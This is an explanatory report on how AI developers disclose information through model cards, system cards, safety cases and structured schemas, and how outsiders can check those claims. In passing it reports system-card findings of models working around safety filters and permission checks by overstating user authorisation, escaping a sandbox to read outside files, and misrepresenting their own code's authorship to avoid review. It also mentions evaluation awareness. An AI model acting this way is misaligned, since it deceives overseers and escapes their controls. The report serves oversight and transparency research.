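# Narrative and structured AI disclosures, and whether outsiders can verify developers' claims

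## What AI developers publish and what checking it requires

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish information about their models, such as a model's purpose, training data, test scores and the harm it could do. A disclosure is any information about a model or the developer's own practices that the developer gives to the public, a regulator or an auditor. The developer has usually run the tests and chosen the data itself, so it holds most of the evidence that outsiders, meaning anyone who does not work for the developer, need to check its claims.

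Most AI disclosures are narrative, meaning free text in which the author chooses what to cover and how to word it. The model card is the best-known kind. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a record of one or two pages that accompanies a trained model and gives its intended uses, training data, test results and limits. One of the paper's sample cards describes a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card breaks error rates down by age and gender, and shows that when the program labels someone as smiling, it is wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

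A system card is longer and covers a whole released product, including its safety tests and the safeguards around the model. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to an engine and the system to the car. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card with each major model.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes a safety case as having a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom (test results, design documents, past experience), and explicit arguments that link the two. In some industries, regulators grant a certificate only if the argument satisfies them.

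A structured disclosure uses predefined fields instead of free text. A schema formally lists these fields and specifies each one's meaning, unit and allowed values. For example, a field for the number of parameters accepts only a number.

### Who reads them

Mitchell and colleagues intended the model card for many readers, including people who build models, organisations deciding whether to adopt one, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions. These readers want different information. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) note that benchmark scores (results on standard tests for comparing models) may help researchers and customers but probably mean little to investors or policymakers. Investors want to know about risks to a company's finances, and governments want to know about effects on society.

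In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) doubt that ordinary consumers can absorb a full disclosure. They prefer rules that serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can then explain the contents to everyone else. Some of this already happens informally. In June 2026 Willison (2026), a software developer and longtime blogger, shared a passage that another reader, Jonathon Ready, had picked out of a 319-page Anthropic system card. The passage described limits on how far Anthropic's Claude models would help people develop frontier language models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, covers a later Anthropic card of more than 200 pages and focuses on what had changed since earlier cards.

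Regulators and auditors read the same documents but may be able to investigate further. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, the Mozilla Foundation told the agency that model cards can give regulators a starting point for an investigation. Auditors may get to see the company's internal records.

### Omissions, false claims and vague statements

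An omission is relevant information that the developer has but leaves out. *Behold Mythos!*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. The writer could identify these omissions because people in the field know roughly what a description of a model contains. A reader who didn't know what to expect would not notice that anything was missing from a long document.

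When a test result is missing, readers can't tell from the gap alone whether the developer is withholding it or nobody ran the test. NTIA compared several developers' cards and found their contents so uneven that readers could hardly "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

A false claim is a statement that does not match the facts, whether by error or intent. Errors are easy to find because developers correct them in public. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, on September 22 because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. For nineteen days, the card contained wrong scores that looked no different from correct ones. Anthropic's corrections are smaller. It removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publication because the words had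 come from a different model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it corrected the setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max effort" to "high effort".

Closer reading would probably not have exposed the HealthBench error, because it came from how OpenAI had run the test. To catch a false claim, an outsider needs a second source for the same fact, such as a new run of the benchmark.

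Vagueness is a different problem, because a second source cannot contradict a vague statement. Brundage and colleagues call a claim verifiable if evidence and arguments can bear on whether it is true, which requires the claim to be precise enough that it could turn out false. They write that claims about AI development are often "too vague to be assessed" with the information available to the public. One typical claim they list is a promise to follow data-usage protocols that the developer has specified, which someone with the protocols and the right records could check. Another is a promise to act in a way that aligns with society's interests, and it is hard to imagine what record would show that a company had broken it.

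Current system cards mix vague descriptions with claims that outsiders can partly check. OpenAI writes that it trained GPT-6 Astra on "diverse datasets", a description that would fit almost any training set. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes the training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. The same section gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, which users can at least probe by asking about events from around that month.

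The only way to fix a vague statement is to get the developer to replace it with a precise one. Vagueness can also hide an omission. Shen and colleagues warn that companies may satisfy a disclosure rule with phrases such as "publicly available online content". Someone checking the disclosure against a list of required topics would then count the training data as covered, even though readers have learned almost nothing about it.

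Accountants have long used a similar trio. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both come from corporate reporting, explain that reporting standards require companies to disclose all "material" information. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it might well change the decisions of a report's main users. This test also helps clarify "relevant" in the definition of an omission, but what counts as relevant depends on the reader. A hospital choosing a model, for example, may care a good deal about a HealthBench score that an investor would skip.

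### Five things to compare a claim with

A reader can often tell that a claim is vague from the wording alone. Finding a falsehood or a gap takes something else to set beside the disclosure, and there are five main candidates:

- A required list. A regulator, a standards body or a group of researchers writes down what a disclosure must contain, and the outsider looks for each item. This finds gaps. It cannot tell a true entry from a false one.
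- Other figures, in the same disclosure or elsewhere. Numbers that describe one model constrain each other, so a mismatch shows that at least one of them is wrong or means something other than it seems to. It does not show which.
- An earlier plan. If a developer recorded which tests it would run before it ran them, an outsider can see whether one has since disappeared or changed.
- The model. Anyone with access can give it the same test again, or study its answers for traces of particular training data.
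- Internal records, such as training logs, datasets and raw test outputs.

Which of a developer's claims outsiders can check depends on their access to the model. For example, Anthropic gives only vetted individuals and organisations direct access to Claude Mythos 5.1, so most people cannot compare its published scores with the model's behaviour. They can use Fable 5.1, which has the same weights (the numbers that training produces), but its extra safeguards block some of the requests that matter most for safety tests. Anthropic also ran most of the evaluations of both versions in-house.

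Shen and colleagues point out that querying a model cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the developer accurately reported its data workers' pay. They also distinguish between checking that a developer used everything on its list of training sources and checking that it left nothing off. The second is very hard unless the checker already knows what to look for. A copyright holder who suspects that a developer used a particular archive therefore has an easier task than a regulator who wants to know that the list is complete.

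### Structured, machine-readable and verified

A disclosure can be structured without being machine-readable. A paper form with numbered boxes has fixed fields, but someone has to type its contents into a computer before software can use them. Nor is every file that a computer can open machine-readable in the full sense, which requires that software can process the contents without a person interpreting them and without loss of meaning. A spreadsheet with columns headed "score 1" and "score 2" loads without trouble and leaves the user guessing what the scores are. (Usage varies. NTIA counts model cards and system cards as ways to give structured disclosures, since they tend to follow recommended headings. The author still decides what to write under each heading, so they are closer to narrative.)

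Neither property makes a statement true. In *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable*, Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues (2026) built software that generates test records while a model is being trained. They tried it on a credit-scoring model, among others. One record for that model names the measure, disparate impact, which is the ratio between two groups' rates of a given outcome. It also gives the measured value for age (0.286) and the rule that the value must exceed a threshold of 0.50, so the result is a fail. The software validates the file against a schema from NIST, the US standards institute. This checks only the record's format, so a wrong number in the same field would also pass validation.

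The article's table of results gives a disparate impact of 0.818 for gender, which passes the threshold of 0.80. A breakdown by group further down gives positive rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, with a ratio of 0.787, which would fail. The two ratios may describe different parts of the data or different outcomes, so the discrepancy is not necessarily an error. Checking the entries against a schema would not show whether it is, because either number is a valid entry.

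Food labels can follow a standard format and still be inaccurate. Advocates of AI disclosure often cite the US nutrition label as a model because it gives the same short list of facts for every product. Shen and colleagues report that when the Food and Drug Administration compared labels with food in random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misrepresented their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture then both stopped verifying labels by random sampling.

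Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness in their own proposal. They wrote that a model card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and they thought standardisation was unlikely to prevent misleading results soon, whether intentional or not. Fixed fields can still make disclosures easier to compare, because a program can find empty fields or compare numbers across a thousand documents that a person would otherwise have to read.

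### An invented disclosure

Suppose a developer releases a language model and publishes four claims about it. Everything in this example is invented, including the news archive and all the numbers.

> (a) The model scores 71.5% on a 198-question test.
>
> (b) The model has 70 billion parameters. We trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using 2×10^24 operations.
>
> (c) The training data did not include news archive X.
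>
> (d) We ran twelve dangerous-capability tests, and all the results fell below the threshold.

In claim (b), parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that make up the training text, and operations are the individual calculations, such as additions and multiplications, that the computers performed during training. News archive X in claim (c) is one publisher's collection of articles. The tests in claim (d) measure whether the model could help someone do serious harm, for example by building a weapon, and the threshold is the level of ability at which the developer would regard the model as dangerous.

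The disclosure is narrative, but the developer could put the same claims into fields. Claim (a) would become a score and a question count, claim (b) would become three numbers, and claim (c) would become a "no" beside the name of the archive. Claim (d) would become the number of tests run and the number below the threshold, both twelve.

Real threshold claims are rarely as clear-cut as (d). In the September card, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of the company's threshold for replacing the rare expertise that novel chemical and biological weapons require. On a test of running online influence campaigns, a variant of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified that result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (too easy to show differences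 between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. To write a sentence like (d), a developer would have to decide how to count such a result.

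## Free-text disclosure in model cards, system cards and safety cases

Mitchell and colleagues gave the first model cards nine headings, but no rules about what to write under them: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Factors are circumstances that might change how well the model works, such as the age of the person in a photograph or the kind of camera. The quantitative analyses give results for each factor. If a card lists age as a factor but gives no results by age, readers can see that something is missing, but they can't see this if the author never lists age.

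Most of the invented developer's claims would fit this template. The test score in claim (a) belongs under quantitative analyses, the model's size in (b) under model details, and the news archive in (c) under training data. The dangerous-capability tests in (d) have no obvious place because Mitchell and colleagues had in mind programs such as smile detectors, which developers don't test for the ability to help build weapons.

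*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) checked ten model cards for 43 items that developers should explain according to ethics guidelines and documentation frameworks. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models trending in early 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. All ten discussed the quality of the data, training or results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, and none described security measures against outside attackers. The sample is very small, and the average card is probably worse, because earlier studies had singled out half of these as good examples.

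### A system card from 2026

System cards have no agreed headings. The table shows how Anthropic divided its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with approximate page counts from the contents list.

| Part | Pages | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 3 | Training data, crowd workers, usage policy, who ran the tests |
| Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations | 31 | Catastrophic risks: chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, a model acting against its developer's wishes |
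| Cyber | 14 | Finding and exploiting software flaws, and how well the safeguards hold |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | 18 | Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias |
| Agentic safety | 13 | Misuse of the model as an agent, and hidden instructions planted in material it reads |
| Alignment assessment | 49 | Deception, honesty, evading oversight |
| Model welfare | 27 | The model's reports about its own situation |
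| Capabilities | 40 | Benchmark scores |

The balance has shifted a long way from the original template. Training data had its own heading in 2018 but now shares less than a page with the training process (although California's AB 2013 requires a separate public statement about it). The sentence on where the data came from is identical to the one in Anthropic's June card for the previous model. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November card for the next model in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences in its training section either. Readers cannot learn much about any one model from a passage that is nearly the same for three in a row, and it gives them no starting point for checking claim (c).

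Other parts of the card are very detailed. For example, Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The model sometimes did so by overstating what the user had authorised, a detail that a regulator's form probably would not have had a field for.

### Measuring what cards leave out

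To measure how complete model cards are in general, researchers mostly count which topics appear. In 2024 Liang and colleagues published an analysis of about 32,000 cards from Hugging Face. Card writers filled in the training section most consistently and most often left out environmental impact, limitations and evaluation.

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, took 100 cards from the same site and recorded whether each one covered 11 topics in detail, only mentioned them or left them out. Over 90% had something on the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needs. About 65% had something on safety evaluation and about 60% on bias, though often only a superficial remark. Interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why a model gives the answers it does, appeared in about 20%. (The paper describes safety-critical topics as often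 falling below 50%. Of the rates in its text, only the one for interpretability does.)

The same cards used 947 different section names. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 of them, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. A program that looked only for the heading "Intended Use" would therefore wrongly report that many cards lacked this information. Mamirov and colleagues had to use software to group similar names before they could compare the cards.

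They then built a scoring system for 50 models. It searches the web for public documents on each of 23 topics, and three language models label what it finds as detailed, mentioned or absent, by majority vote. The whole exercise cost less than $3. The topics are weighted to total 100 points per model. Deceptive behaviour, hallucinations (confident false statements) and child safety are worth four points each, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each of these topics. They lost 148 on deceptive behaviour (about three quarters), 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. As with any checklist, the scores do not measure whether the details are true.

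Larger samples suggest that the completeness of model cards varies with a model's popularity and task. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) examined 123,013 Hugging Face model cards collected in August 2025, all for models with an associated scientific paper. Cards for popular models were more complete. Cards for text-generation models, which made up most of the sample, were somewhat less complete than others (a rank correlation of −0.153, where zero means no relationship). The paper also cites an analysis of two million models on the site, which found that documentation got worse as developers turned to templates and automatic generation. Counting headings can overstate how much a card discloses, because a template can fill every section without adding any information about the model.

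The usual measure of large companies' transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which each year scores the companies that build the large general-purpose models behind many other products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) presents the third edition. The 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100, 17 points below the previous year, according to the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. IBM scored 95, the highest mark any company has received. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that the companies as a group disclose little or nothing about their models' environmental and societal effects.

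The drop of 17 points is hard to interpret because the Stanford team changed the indicators in this edition, making several of them stricter, and scored four companies for the first time (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney). Either change could lower the average even if no company became more secretive. The scores also rest on two kinds of evidence. Seven companies, including IBM, OpenAI and Google, submitted reports about their own models, while the index team wrote the reports for the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

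Completeness scores also depend on the list of items the scorer uses, so a score means little without its list. Mamirov and colleagues scored Anthropic and xAI at about 80%, while the group of companies in Stanford's scoring that included both averaged 41. These results don't contradict each other, because the two projects scored different models and gave different weights to safety tests.

### How an omission stays hidden

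Without a fixed list of what developers must report, readers can best judge a card by comparing it with the developer's previous one, but developers change what they test from one release to the next.

Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has about 14 pages headed "Evaluation awareness", on whether the model can tell that it is being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a test might behave better in it than elsewhere. The September card's contents list has no such heading. The four or so pages on the model's internals could cover the topic, but only a reader who remembered the June card would think to look there. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute have their own headings in the June card but not in the September one, and Mowshowitz's review shows such a heading again in November.

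The benchmarks reported also change. GPQA Diamond, BrowseComp and Vending-Bench have headings in June but not in September, and Terminal-Bench moved from version 2.1 to version 4.0. There are good reasons to retire a benchmark, mainly that strong models all do well on it, and Anthropic still compares the new model with its predecessor in September. But readers cannot easily tell whether a particular test was dropped because it had become too easy or because the new model did badly on it.

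Undefined terms can also hide changes in a developer's risk assessment. In the June summary, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from the model acting against its developer's wishes as "low". On June 25 it corrected this to "very low", to match the body of the card. In September it raised the assessment to "low rather than very low". Someone who read the June summary in the two weeks before the correction, and then read the September one, could have seen "low" both times and missed the increase. Neither summary gives a probability for "low" or "very low".

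Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about the biological weapons section of the November card. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the experts' work without Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model had not reached its higher threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed, but he wanted to know what number would have changed that judgement. Without such a number, outsiders cannot check whether the model is below the threshold.

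Developers can also publish only favorable results. If the invented developer ran fifteen dangerous-capability tests and left out the three that came out badly, claim (d) could still be literally true, because it did run the other twelve. Comparisons with rivals also leave room for selection. Anthropic generally takes other companies' scores from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, so the scores it compares may come from different testers using different settings.

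Finally, the text can change after publication. In the original June card, Anthropic wrote that its limits on help with building frontier language models (the subject of the passage Willison shared) "will not be visible to the user". Two days later the company changed the safeguard to send such requests to a different Claude model, and rewrote the description to match. Anthropic noted in its changelog that it had replaced an earlier version but did not reproduce the old passage there. That passage survives because a reader had pasted it into an online discussion on the day of release.

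Another entry in the same changelog concerns BenchCAD, a computer-aided design benchmark. For 16 days, Anthropic described a grading change that it had not applied to its published scores, so an outsider who re-ran the test from the description would have used the wrong grading. In April, Anthropic also had to revise its account of an outside group's findings on Claude Mythos Preview because, it noted, it had not used the latest version of the group's report. These corrections are to Anthropic's credit, and readers know about them only because it lists them. If a developer replaces a file without listing the changes, readers need an old copy to notice them.

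### What free text can carry

The best argument for narrative disclosure is that some of the most useful facts in these cards are ones nobody had thought to ask for. When Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public, it added two risks to its analysis: that the model might undermine research at other AI developers, and that it might undermine decisions inside major governments. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in its sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it. An outside tester had spotted the incident, and Anthropic reported it despite rating it as minor. A form could include a field for sandbox escapes now that someone has described one.

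Free text also lets developers explain their reasons. Anthropic attributes the September increase in the risk level from "very low" to "low" to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests, and no single bad score prompted it. A field with a menu of risk levels would record the new level without the explanation. The June card includes five worked examples of the model's failings. In one, Claude tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review. An engineer would learn much more from an account of one such case than from a count of them.

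Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, make the related argument that regulators may do better to let developers choose their methods and explain them, because specific rules go out of date and developers know more than regulators do about how to test their own systems. But rules are usually public, short and clear-cut, which makes it easier for third parties to see whether a company has followed them. Buhl and colleagues prefer explanation for frontier models, but suggest that regulators add fixed rules for dangers they understand well.

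All of this depends on the developer choosing to write the explanation. A company can leave a sandbox escape out of the card, and readers won't be able to tell from the text that anything is missing.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is still free text, but its author must show how the evidence leads to the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues divide it into four parts. The scope states which system the case covers and under what conditions, such as whether anyone can download the model or users can only access it through the company's servers. The objective defines "safe enough", in one of their examples as a chance of less than one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports the smallest of them. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer has argued otherwise.

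Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments for AI into four types:

- Inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: it might be able to, but the safeguards would prevent it.
- Trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves well.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Claim (d) is an inability argument with most of the steps missing. Inability arguments are the simplest type, and Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on them. They also expected these arguments to stop working as models improved, which has begun to happen. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. For that danger, a developer can no longer argue inability and has to show that its safeguards work.

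*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks, using two main moves. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones, such as one for each kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can test directly with a testable one, such as a claim about performance on a set of exercises. Each move needs an extra assumption, which the paper calls a side-claim. Decomposition assumes that the list of narrower claims is complete, and substitution assumes that the exercises resemble real attacks.

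Here is one branch for claim (d), adapted from their template, with invented details and numbers. Suppose one of the twelve tests is a set of 40 exercises in which the player has to break into a practice computer system.

| Step | What the developer writes | Where the reader has to take its word |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk. | That the developer has put the limit of "unacceptable" in a sensible place |
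| Sub-claim | The model cannot make an untrained person as good at breaking into computers as an apprentice in the field. | That this and the other sub-claims cover every serious danger |
| Lower sub-claim | The model solves fewer of the exercises than apprentices do. | That the exercises resemble real attacks |
| Evidence | The model solved 14 of the 40. Apprentices solved 22 on average. | That the developer tried hard to get the best out of the model, and reported every run |

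Someone who reads only claim (d) relies on the developer at all four points without being told about any of them. The safety case discloses all four, but some are easier to challenge than others. A security expert with no access to the company can argue that the exercises are unlike real attacks or that the list leaves out a danger. The evidence is harder to challenge, because an outsider would need the model or the company's records to find out whether the developer had a better run that it did not mention.

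The top claim is vague even here. Goemans and colleagues deliberately chose the word "unacceptable" over a numerical limit because they think nobody can yet measure the risks of frontier AI reliably enough to compare them with one. A precise probability would suggest more rigour than the methods have. That seems right, but the vague wording means two honest readers could accept every other line of the table and still disagree about the first.

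Goemans and colleagues also ask the author to write down "defeaters", reasons why a claim might fail despite the evidence. An obvious defeater for this branch is that users may connect the model to better tools than the testers had. If that helped the model solve eight more exercises, it would match the apprentices and the sub-claim would fail. The developer could repeat the test with better tools or limit how long the case remains valid. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer allows for a year's expected improvement in prompting and tools, and has to write a new case once the model has passed that margin.

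Goemans and colleagues separate familiar kinds of cyberattack from new ones, and their template gives less support to its claim about new ones. They cannot offer a test for these, since nobody knows what to test for. They rely instead on evidence that the developer will watch for new attacks, revise the safety case if it finds any, and respond effectively. These are plans, and a reader has to trust the developer to carry them out. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who study safety engineering, object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the template links this evidence directly to the claim without arguing why it is enough.

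### Safety cases that only confirm

Safety cases have failed in older industries. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had been flying for about thirty years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They had left about 40% of the hazards on their list "open" and about 30% "unclassified".

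Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to interpret doubtful evidence in its favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She would prefer engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe. AI companies are prone to the same bias when they assess their own systems, and launch dates add pressure to conclude that those systems are safe.

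Feakins and colleagues, who favour safety cases, call the result "paper safety" and think AI developers are at risk of it. Most published proposals for AI concentrate on tests run just before release. In aviation, they write, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because it stayed up during tests. A proper safety case would therefore start before training and record, for instance, what the developer did to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases are bad for clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development.

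Listing defeaters partly counters confirmation bias, because the author has to write down how the argument could be wrong. But the author chooses which defeaters to include, and can pick those that are easy to answer. Independent review is a stronger safeguard. Buhl and colleagues want someone other than the author to examine each case before the decision-makers see it, and to repeat some of the tests. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave criticised QinetiQ for supporting the sign-off without properly checking the work. Review protects against a biased author only if the reviewer reads the evidence and is free to reject the case.

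Buhl and colleagues found few empirical studies of whether safety cases make systems safer, partly because the relevant accidents are rare, though most practitioners think the method works. They also warn that a company may not publish its safety case in full, and that the document may be too long and technical for third parties to follow. The public may then have only the system card, while the regulator or auditor reads the argument behind it.

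## Structured disclosure through required fields, templates and schemas

When every developer has to fill in the same fields, readers can see which answers are missing. Turning a system card into this kind of disclosure takes a fixed template, then tags, then automatic checks. Claim (d), that all twelve dangerous-capability tests came out below the threshold, shows what each step adds.

In a PDF, the claim is one sentence in a few hundred pages. Someone comparing fifty developers would have to find the equivalent sentence in each document and work out whether every developer means the same thing by "test". A template puts the same questions in the same order for everyone, so readers know where to look, although a developer can still write "a wide range" in the box for the number of tests. Tagging attaches a label from the schema to each value, so software can collect the number of tests from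 all fifty files. Software can also check each file on submission and reject it if it breaks a rule. Listed companies in the US already file their accounts this way, using the tagging standard XBRL.

One of the invented developer's twelve tests was the set of 40 break-in exercises, of which the model solved 14 and apprentices solved 22 on average. As a record, it might look like this:

| Field | Value |
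|---|---|
| Test name | Break-in exercises |
| Test version | 2.0 |
| Number of items | 40 |
| Threshold | 22 solved |
| Result | 14 solved |
| Model version | 1.0 |
| Date of test | 2026-10-12 |

The developer would file twelve of these, and software could apply three rules to them:

1. No field may be empty. The result must be a whole number from 0 to the number of items, or a code from a short list, such as "withheld".
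2. The model version must match the version that the developer is releasing.
3. The developer may state that all results fell below the threshold only if the result is lower than the threshold in every record.

The first rule catches a typing error such as 41 out of 40. The second catches a developer that tested an early version of the model and released a later one. But if the model solved 24 exercises and someone typed 14, the record passes all three rules. A file with twelve good records also passes, even if the developer ran fifteen tests. To expose the three missing tests, a regulator would need its own list of tests that every developer must report.

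The rules also let the developer pick any threshold. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers make similar choices throughout their safety work, such as which evaluations count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. In the record above, that might mean adding a field for the reason the developer chose 22.

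### Four kinds of empty answer

Suppose the form also has a field for how many times the model escaped its sandbox during testing. A developer with no number to report could handle the field in four ways.

| Entry | What it tells the reader |
|---|---|
| None | The developer looked and found no escapes. |
| Not measured | The developer did not look. |
| Withheld | The developer has an answer and will not publish it. |
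| (blank) | Any of the above, or somebody forgot. |

Separate codes would solve the problem NTIA had with model cards, where readers could not tell whether a developer was withholding information or didn't have it. They would also make it riskier for a developer to hide a bad result. In a system card, the developer can leave the result out, but entering "not measured" for a test it ran would be a false claim that a single internal email could disprove.

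Existing formats vary in how well they record why an answer is missing. SPDX, a format for listing the parts of a software product, has separate values for "none" and "no assertion". But "no assertion" can mean that the author tried to find out and failed, never tried, or chose not to say, and these are the cases that most need to be distinguished in AI disclosures.

"N/A" can be just as ambiguous. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticks "yes" to having obtained private datasets from third parties, and writes "N/A" where it should list any that are publicly known. This could mean that none are publicly known or that OpenAI preferred not to name them. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) advises developers to state explicitly when a field does not apply or when they have no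 information for it.

### Formats that already exist

Several formats for AI disclosures exist, and they have got to very different points on the way from PDF to checked data.

| Format | What it describes | Who uses it | Can software check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | Sources and rough size of the training data | Developers of general-purpose models, for the public | No, it is a word-processor document |
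| Model Documentation Form | A model's design, size, training and energy use | Developers, mainly for regulators and business customers | No |
| STREAM | How a developer ran and scored chemical and biological tests | Developers, for readers of their reports | No |
| AI Cards | A high-risk AI system, its use and its risks | A research proposal | Yes |
| SPDX and CycloneDX | The parts of a software product, including models and datasets | Software suppliers, for their customers | Yes |
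| Croissant | The contents and layout of a dataset | Publishers of datasets, for people who train models | Yes |

The Model Documentation Form is part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code from July 2025 that helps developers comply with the AI Act. It has fields for the number of parameters and the computing power used in training, so it would cover most of claim (b). But the public usually won't see the answers. Developers keep the form ready for regulators who ask for it, share parts with companies that build on the model, and decide whether to publish any of it. Not all developers have agreed to use the form. Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI signed the code's chapter on safety and security but declined the one on transparency.

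*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to claim (d). It sets out what a developer should report about a test of chemical or biological capabilities, including what the test measures, how the developer ran it and how the result affected its decisions. A reader can use the paper's three-page template to mark what is missing, but a person has to judge whether each answer is good enough.

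*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposes a one-page summary for people, with a machine-readable version, for the high-risk systems that the AI Act regulates, such as software that watches students during exams. The team had to build the schema itself because the European Commission had not asked the standards bodies for one on documentation. This leaves room for disagreement about what the law requires, and two earlier analyses of its documentation rules, both by members of the same team, counted 20 and 50 items of information.

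SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for software bills of materials, which list a product's components like ingredients. If someone finds a flaw in a component, customers can check whether their product contains it. CycloneDX added fields for model cards in 2023, and SPDX added fields for AI models and datasets in 2024. Some fields are loosely defined. For example, CycloneDX introduced its test score field as plain text, so both "excellent" and "71.5" would pass validation.

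Croissant, a metadata format from the industry group MLCommons, describes datasets so that software can load them without a person having to interpret the columns. It suits published datasets, but the training data of the largest commercial models mostly stays private, so Croissant does not help outsiders verify claim (c).

Software can check parts lists and descriptions of public datasets. Outsiders have more reason to compare dangerous-capability tests, but the best format listed here for those tests is still a template for people to read.

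### California leaves the form open

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data, and they take opposite approaches to format. California's AB 2013, which has applied since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation covering 12 topics on their own websites, but it prescribes no layout. The topics, listed in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them.

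According to Shen and colleagues, industry objections led legislators to loosen the bill by replacing "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and accepting a general range for the number of data points.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in five short paragraphs. It gives dataset size as "trillions of tokens" and acknowledges that the datasets include data that "may be protected by copyright". Google posted a similarly brief statement covering products from Search and YouTube to Gemini. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three, with some information on how the company acquired and processed its data, but they judged none of them specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

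Smaller companies have used other layouts. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) has numbered headings such as "Sources and Owners of Datasets", while QuillBot's *AI Models and Training Data* is a list of questions on a help page. To compare these documents, a reader would have to build the table by hand and guess which sentence covers which topic.

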